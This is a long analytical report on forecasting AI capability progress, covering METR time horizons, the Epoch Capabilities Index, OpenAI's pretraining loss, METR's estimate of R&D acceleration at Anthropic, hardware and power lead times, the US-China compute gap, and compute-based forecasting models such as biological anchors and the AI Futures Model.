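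METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains why that looked much too low by March. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the forecast time from the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work.

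| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | December 2028 | July 2027 |
| 12 hours | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 66 hours | November 2026 | June 2026 |

Even on the faster trend, uncertainty about this one model moves the date by 13 months, about as much as choosing between the two trends does.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Only 19 software tasks took longer, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also often guessed how long people would need for the longest tasks instead of timing them.

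In November 2026 METR published new results, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

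A single horizon in hours hides this difference, but a forecast of AI research must account for both kinds of ability. Even in programming, work that passes an automatic check may not be good enough to use. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

Very long tasks raise a more basic problem because they are often many short tasks put together. Cotra points out that one person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, whereas several people can share a month-long project. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and every larger project could be divided into such tasks, the horizon would no longer limit what they could do. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring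 difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would distinguish work that must be done in sequence from work that many people can do at once.

Equal multiples of human time also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate progress in the years when models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range, but it does not explain why the trend stayed fast in 2025, when the leading models were mostly past that range.

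### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Epoch AI uses a similar method for a separate index of mathematics, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

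1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests, provided that other models link the tests. The size of a point is arbitrary. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The break in September 2024 coincides with the first reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better results from a long chain of thought. Epoch AI finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best score among non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that 6.5-point interval equals more than five months of progress.

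Slopes over short periods are even less certain. The record rose from 156.2 in early February 2026 to Fable 5's 162.5 in June, a rate of 18 points a year. No model released by the start of August beat Fable 5, so the rate from February to August was 13 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the later data. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress will stay at the new rate or keep getting faster.

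A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also has only a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up all concentrate on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. They also share a possible flaw in that researchers choose benchmarks with current models in mind. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measures would be.

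### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the base model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots these figures against release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. With loss measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year afterwards. Loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

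The usual scaling laws would predict the opposite. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so as that loss shrinks, steady growth in compute should lower it by less each year. Something other than steady growth in compute must therefore have affected either the models or the measurement.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and that it may not have corrected the measurement for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide progress before 2026, although it would not explain the steep fall afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

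### Why loss and the index disagree

By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives a closer comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, whose losses were roughly equal but whose capability scores were 127 and 149. (Epoch AI's own table has them at about 129 and 147.)

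Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which cannot affect the base model's loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that loss is a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists drawbacks to using it to set limits on AI development, as OpenAI had proposed.

The two measures can therefore both be right. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI improved its models mainly through post-training, and a forecaster who watched only loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped. In 2026 pretraining improved quickly as well, but a better base model raises the ECI only after the developer has post-trained and released it. Nobody knows how many ECI points a given fall in loss corresponds to, so loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that capability will improve seven times as fast.

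Loss can also stay flat while algorithms become more efficient. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach GPT-4's loss, a developer can use the saved compute to make a model that is cheaper to run instead of one that predicts text better.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR has looked most closely at the pace of progress at one company, Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

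METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Progress that took two years at the earlier rate would take one year at twice that rate, about 18 months at 1.3 times and 8 months at 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), AECI's slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.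 METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks could have raised the 1.9 figure, and that AECI may not reflect progress on less clearly defined work.

Anthropic's own numbers were similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

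Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe where they depended on redacted material. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the argument.

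Part of the acceleration could be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone might fit a jump at Claude Mythos with no change in slope, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. The distinction matters for forecasts because a jump brings every later date forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more than near ones.

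### What caused the accelerations

The simplest alternative to a general acceleration as an explanation for OpenAI's loss is that the company had fallen behind its own plans. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and could then apply two years of research, along with computing power it had not been able to use, within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would also leave enough time for another large training run.

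GPT-4.5 supports this explanation. It was an unusually large model, and when OpenAI released it in February 2025 it already had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. So at least some of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had already reached. If gw is right, the average rate since 2022, about 0.045 a year, is a better guide to the future than either of METR's two lines. It is twice the slow rate but less than a third of the fast one. Because a backlog can only be used up once, a continued steep fall through 2027 would be strong evidence against gw's explanation.

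Anthropic's acceleration may have been a late version of what happened at OpenAI in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the ECI's 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's came in late 2025, and each company sped up once, roughly twofold. Nobody credits coding agents with the first acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time, so large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both. The commenter Popst similarly argues that the ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI was much help to researchers with their code.

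This is a good argument against treating the two breaks as the start of repeated doublings in the speed of progress. It is less convincing as a complete explanation of Anthropic's progress, because METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, and METR already accepts that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025. The explanation also does not establish how long the faster rate will last. If the boost fades as reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute, it will leave the long-run trend less than a year ahead, according to the comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*.

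More ordinary inputs could matter too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic, but a company can give its researchers more chips for experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. Anthropic has also been hiring. dprkay notes that two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favored an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

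METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls, some staff estimated speed-ups as high as twelvefold, but METR gave these responses little weight. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implied coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Doubling their output would not necessarily double the company's progress, because researchers still wait for experiments. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on their own.

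The 80% figure makes a large difference to the pace multiplier, which is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI help. If Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 and the multiplier 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI supplies only 20%, the multiplier is about 1.1. Both multipliers ignore any AI help in the earlier period. A speed-up caused by AI could grow as models improve, while one caused by hiring or by a catch-up in reinforcement learning would not, so forecasters who agree that the pace of progress has doubled can still expect very different dates.

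### How fast do algorithms improve?

The yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is just as disputed. Epoch AI has used a threefold gain in one calculation and guessed tenfold elsewhere. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in a direct experiment. They trained small models with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, using different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025.

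At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A hundredfold reduction would take 7.3 years at that rate, 4.2 years at threefold a year and two years at tenfold a year.

The experiment covers only pretraining and only published methods, so it misses reinforcement learning and whatever the leading companies keep secret. It compares models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed text would not be a fair test of models trained on different data. Some gains get larger with scale, as the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed, so a result at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP may greatly understate the gains in a run a million times bigger.

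Better data, by contrast, may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they can't absorb much, while large ones can use almost anything. They also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible. A measure of compute saved at a fixed small scale misses this benefit, and a forecaster who adds the benefit to the growth of training compute may count the same progress twice.

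The split between data and models also affects whether the rate will last. Developers can filter the internet's text only so many times, and Patel and Han did not test whether text written by AI can replace it. But automated researchers could choose data by trial and error, training many small models on different mixtures and keeping what works.

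## Hardware supply and compute slowdowns

A trend in capability per year will continue only if developers keep adding compute at the usual rate. They can't use the compute they pay for until manufacturers have made the chips and memory, builders have finished the site, and the site has enough electricity. These waits get longer as clusters get larger.

### From an order to a working cluster

The estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Lead time here means the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

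| What the investment requires | Size of compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

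In 2025 a shortage of packaging, the last stage of chip production, held back the supply of AI chips. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts, has since become scarce too. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), it takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

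Until then, memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts (GW) of new AI servers a year. A fixed limit on yearly additions turns exponential growth into linear growth. For example, if servers drawing 50 GW were already running, adding 25 GW a year would increase capacity by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. Better chips could still raise compute per gigawatt.

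Electrical equipment can take even longer. According to the IEA, the average wait for a transformer is two to three years, while gas turbines could take around five years and grid connections five to ten years in many places. Yet the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Developers can manage this by choosing places where power is available, or by applying for permits and connections before they have secured all their funding.

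The waits can also overlap. Suppose a developer orders everything on the same day, and the chips take six months, the building two years and the transformers two and a half years. The cluster can start after two and a half years, and finishing the building or getting the chips sooner would not change that date.

Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power from gas on site. The IEA calculates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a reliable supply would need 30–70% more generating capacity than the site's demand, and turbines are scarce. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

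A finished building also takes time to start operating. Epoch AI has tracked Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with satellite images. According to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August. For a fourth, completed by about September, Epoch AI allows three months to install the servers. Its default for American sites is 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, according to its data on construction times.

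Announced capacity is a poor guide to future compute. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). But in some major growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than today's peak demand, according to a Chinese news report on the same outlook, Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, about equal to the United Kingdom's peak demand. Local opposition can also stop projects. In the second quarter of 2025 alone, 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion were stalled or delayed.

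### Does a longer wait mean slower growth?

If every hardware order takes an extra year, compute arrives a year later but can still grow at the same rate. Epoch AI expects slower growth because investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once. They will pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting products earn, and decide on the next.

In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, and that this would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035.

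The five-year delay assumes that each expansion has to wait until the previous one is running. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about five 2.2-fold expansions, and the extra waits add up to about five years. If OpenAI could order each expansion before the previous one was running, the delay would be only the extra lead time on the last order, which is less than two years. Epoch AI accepts that lead times may grow more slowly than it expects, and that better benchmarks could let investors judge a model's value without waiting for sales.

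Growth at the largest sites has not slowed so far. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *Ben Cottier* page lists a doubling time of ten months for the record in power. Capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so compute per watt must have improved about 1.43-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest site could get no more power, its compute would double only every 23 months.

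The outlook for the whole industry is for slower growth. The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and it expects this use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. If compute per watt keeps improving 1.43-fold a year, growth in the world's AI compute would slow from about 2.1-fold a year to about 1.8-fold. The leading developers could still increase their compute faster than this by buying a larger share of the chips.

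Developers can also move chips between final training runs, experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if growth in total compute slowed. Suppose a developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and its largest training run takes up 10% of it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that share rises to 15% after one year and 23% after two. This leaves a smaller share for customers and for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

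### A model of slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that connects compute growth to the growth of METR's time horizon. It has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

In the first equation, *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of current algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how quickly algorithms improve. *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much running more experiments helps, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

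Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a percentage rate proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. When experimental compute grows steadily, this rate settles at the point where *A*<sup>*β*</sup> grows as fast as *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>:

growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of *E*

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into:

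growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

Here *γ* is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms unchanged. The time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in the model *γ* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

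Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at 0.454 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*. With these values, ten times as much training compute would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stayed the same. Ten times as much compute for both training and experiments would eventually make it 7.7 times as long, because algorithms would also improve.

Growth rates in the model are logarithmic. If compute grows fivefold a year, halving its growth rate reduces that to the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold, a year. A time horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would then double every 14 months.

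### How good is the evidence?

The model predicts that, for a family of AI models with the same algorithms, a graph of time horizon against training compute is a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. It also predicts that the lines for different families have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each include models of several sizes.

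They fitted one slope to 30 data points, allowing a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was relatively little for the biggest one. Replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same estimated pretraining loss raised the explained share to 94.9%.

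This supports a steady relationship between training compute and the time horizon over about four orders of magnitude. But it covers only two model families, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. Some flattening remained after the adjustment.

The experiment also can't test whether experimental compute determines algorithmic progress, because it deliberately holds algorithms constant. That part of the model relies on the historical trends, which cover years when many things grew exponentially, including the number of researchers. The model implies a plausible rate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

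### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implies.

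A slowdown delays every later doubling of the time horizon, so milestones that need more doublings slip further. Models have shorter time horizons at 80% reliability than at 50%, so they need more doublings to reach a one-month horizon at 80%. The table shows an illustrative case in which the slowdown begins today, with time horizons of 10 hours at 50% reliability and 2 hours at 80%.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 14 months |
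|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours), 50% | 2.0 | 14 months | 28 months |
| One working month (167 hours), 50% | 4.1 | 28 months | 57 months |
| One working month, 80% | 6.4 | 45 months | 89 months |

The delays would be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real. In a version of the forecast that allows for this flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

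### Can research labour make up for missing compute?

The model leaves out researchers, so having more or better ones would not speed up algorithmic progress unless they also got more compute for experiments. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, become better researchers as a result, and repeatedly speed up progress without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that this assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

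They also calculated that, if human researchers matter, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so a 7-month doubling time would become about 13 months. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff has been growing only 1.6-fold a year.

AI systems could increase research labour much faster than hiring can. With the same estimates, growth in the time horizon is proportional to

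1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour

If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, halving its logarithmic rate, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to cancel the effect. The formula probably understates the labour growth needed, because it lets labour replace compute without limit, whereas in practice researchers eventually have to wait for experiments.

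Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI progress doesn't depend on compute alone. Anthropic's pace increased, and METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2024, without a matching acceleration in training compute. A fixed ratio between growth in compute and growth in capability can't explain this. AI assistance might explain it, as METR guessed for Anthropic. Reinforcement learning might also explain it, if it gave developers more capability from the same compute.

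None of this amounts to runaway acceleration. Anthropic's merged code increased eightfold, but the pace of progress only about doubled, as one would expect if experiments still limited progress.

The faster trend changes which milestones a slowdown would affect. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability around March 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection starts. The 2033 forecast for that milestone therefore looks much too late, although a slowdown from 2028 could still delay milestones for longer tasks and higher reliability.

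### The compute gap between the United States and China

China has plenty of electricity but far fewer advanced AI chips, partly because of American export controls. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger campus has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, yet Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. In August 2024, the largest site in the world had as much capacity as Horinger has now, so by this measure China is a little over two years behind.

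The gap in electrical capacity is much smaller. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 GW of data centres of all kinds in the United States and over 24 GW in China, where a developer can build 100 MW in 12 months. Faster construction can't close the gap in compute if there aren't enough good chips to fill the data centres. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, has about 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each have about 2.5 times. Nvidia also makes many more chips, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

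A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a large part of Huawei's problem. Chinese production should ease the shortage by 2028, but by then Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

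Many Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger, so counting only sites inside China misses much of the compute that Chinese companies use.

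A developer with less compute also falls less far behind if it can learn from its rivals. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with the time horizon doubling every 7 months, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about 21 months behind if it had to discover every algorithm itself, but about 11 months behind if it could copy all its rival's algorithms. With a doubling every 3.5 months, the lags would be about 10 and 5 months.

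## How forecasting models turn work into dates

The compute-slowdown model assumes that only compute drives AI research, so it can't forecast what happens once AI systems do much of the research themselves. To include that, a forecaster has to convert hardware to training compute, training compute to ability, and ability back to the speed of research. The best-known early forecast left out the last conversion.

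### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked in which year a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first step was to estimate how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

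A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading. Cotra's central estimate was that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020.

Cotra's central estimate was that a model with *P* parameters would need 1,700 × *P*<sup>0.8</sup> examples. A model with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, would need about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> examples.

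An example's length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. With one-second examples, training takes 10<sup>16</sup> × 1 × 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>, or 6.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. With year-long examples, it takes 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP.

Cotra thought any horizon length from one second to several years was plausible, and considered this the biggest uncertainty in the estimate. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have needed whole generations to select for brains that learned better, which would suggest a long horizon. But developers can often find earlier signs of success. OpenAI Five learned to play Dota very well with a horizon of about two minutes, far less than the length of a game.

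Cotra put 65% of the weight on this formula, divided among short, medium and long examples. Another 25% went to cruder comparisons, including all the computation a brain performs while growing up (about 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP) and all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution (about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP). The last 10% covered the possibility that every estimate was far too low. The estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the final answer depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by judgment.

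The second step was to estimate when someone could pay for the compute needed for training. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

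### How much the example length matters

Lengthening training examples from one second to one year multiplies the training compute by about 32 million, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that adds 11.5 years to the forecast. Cotra's trends combine to only about 2.5-fold growth a year, even before spending reaches its limit, and at that rate the longer examples add 19 years. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold, both a year, they add 6.4 years.

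Faster growth therefore brings the date forward and makes the example length matter less. The dates in this table are illustrative. They are based on a training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in mid-2024 and threefold yearly gains in algorithms since 2020, and they assume that effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year.

| Example length | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Illustrative date |
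|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% | early 2028 |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | spring 2030 |
| 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% | mid-2032 |

Hardware shortages make 15-fold growth until 2032 doubtful, so the later dates are probably too early. Still, a forecaster could accept all of Cotra's biological assumptions and get a date about twenty years before 2050. The dates from Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which uses the same kind of compute estimate but lets AI speed up research, have also moved earlier. The model originally gave 2040 for human-level AI, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

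An affordable training run could also take too long. Cotra noted that with long training examples, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person, or training would take too much wall-clock time. If each update required a subjective year, the model ran through that year in one hour, and training needed 100,000 updates in sequence, the run would last more than 11 years even with unlimited hardware. The formula counts only operations, so the forecast date doesn't include this wait.

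### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model sets the brain aside and estimates the compute needed for a milestone from trends in what AI can already do. It then simulates a leading AI company in five steps:

1. Estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder (AC), which is AI good enough that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code.
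2. Project how much compute and how many human researchers the company will have.
3. Add the coding done by people and by AI, which determines how quickly the company can set up experiments.
4. Estimate research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, which determines how much each experiment is worth.
5. Convert the experiments into better algorithms, and so into more effective compute and better AI, then return to step 3.

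Two other important milestones follow AC. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the research taste of the best human researcher and can fully automate AI research. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists at almost any kind of mental work.

Faster coding shortens each research cycle, and better research taste reduces the number of cycles needed. Suppose a cycle takes 28 days, with 14 for planning and coding and 14 for running the experiment. If AI does the planning and coding 30 times faster, the cycle still takes 14.5 days, so research goes only 1.9 times as fast. In an August 2026 revision by AI Futures Project, forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that the best researcher's taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. If that means a quarter as many cycles, the combined speed-up is 7.7 times.

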